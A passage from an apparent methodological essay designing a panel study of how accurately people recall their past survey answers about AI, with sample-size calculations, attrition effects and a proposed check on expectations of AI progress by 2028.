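- Everyone would also recall an answer from the same 2022 survey on a subject where opinion has barely moved. Mistakes there would show how much people simply forget.
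- Members who joined after 2022 would say what they think they would have answered then. Pew could compare their total with the real one from December 2022, which would show how far an ordinary poll without old records goes wrong.

The main result would be the difference between the share who recall an answer and the share who really gave it. Let *d* be that difference and *s* the share of people who misremember in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting *d* at the usual 95% level, a simple random sample needs about

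*n* = 7.84 × (*s* − *d*²)/*d*²

people, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Suppose that 30% misremember. If recall hides two thirds of the 14-point rise in concern, as it did with the students' change of mind about spanking, *d* is about nine points and 280 people are enough. If *d* is only five points, the study needs about 930. Weighting as uneven as in Pew's 2021 survey would raise these numbers to roughly 650 and 2,200.

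Pew could probably manage that. Its December 2022 survey had 11,004 respondents. If a third of them are still on the panel and 86% of those reply, as panel members did in July 2023, about 3,150 people would answer. Comparing the two question orders would take far more people, because each half of the sample has its own sampling error. Detecting a five-point difference between the halves would take more than 8,000 people after weighting, so Pew could detect only a large effect of question order.

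Attrition is less of a problem here than in a study of change, because each person's memory is compared with their own record. It could still skew estimates for the public as a whole, since people who left the panel may have cared less about AI and remember less of what they said. If recall bias were six points among the third who stayed and nine points among the two thirds who left, the study would understate the true figure of eight points by two. Pew could look for signs of this by comparing members who reply at once with those who need several reminders.

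Asking the same people repeatedly may be the larger problem. A member who answered Pew's question in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 could easily recall the wrong year's answer, and if they recall a later one, it is likely to be closer to their present view. Since only 3,488 people answered in June 2026, Pew could compare them with members it left out of that wave.

None of these panels could be used to check the 51%, because none recorded how fast people expected AI to develop. To do that, a pollster would need to collect new forecasts. The pollster could ask panel members now how likely AI is to be able to do certain well-defined tasks by the end of 2028, with "I have no idea" among the answers. In 2029, the pollster could ask the same people Quinnipiac's question, have them recall their forecasts, and count how many of those who say "faster than I expected" had forecast slower progress than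 actually occurred.
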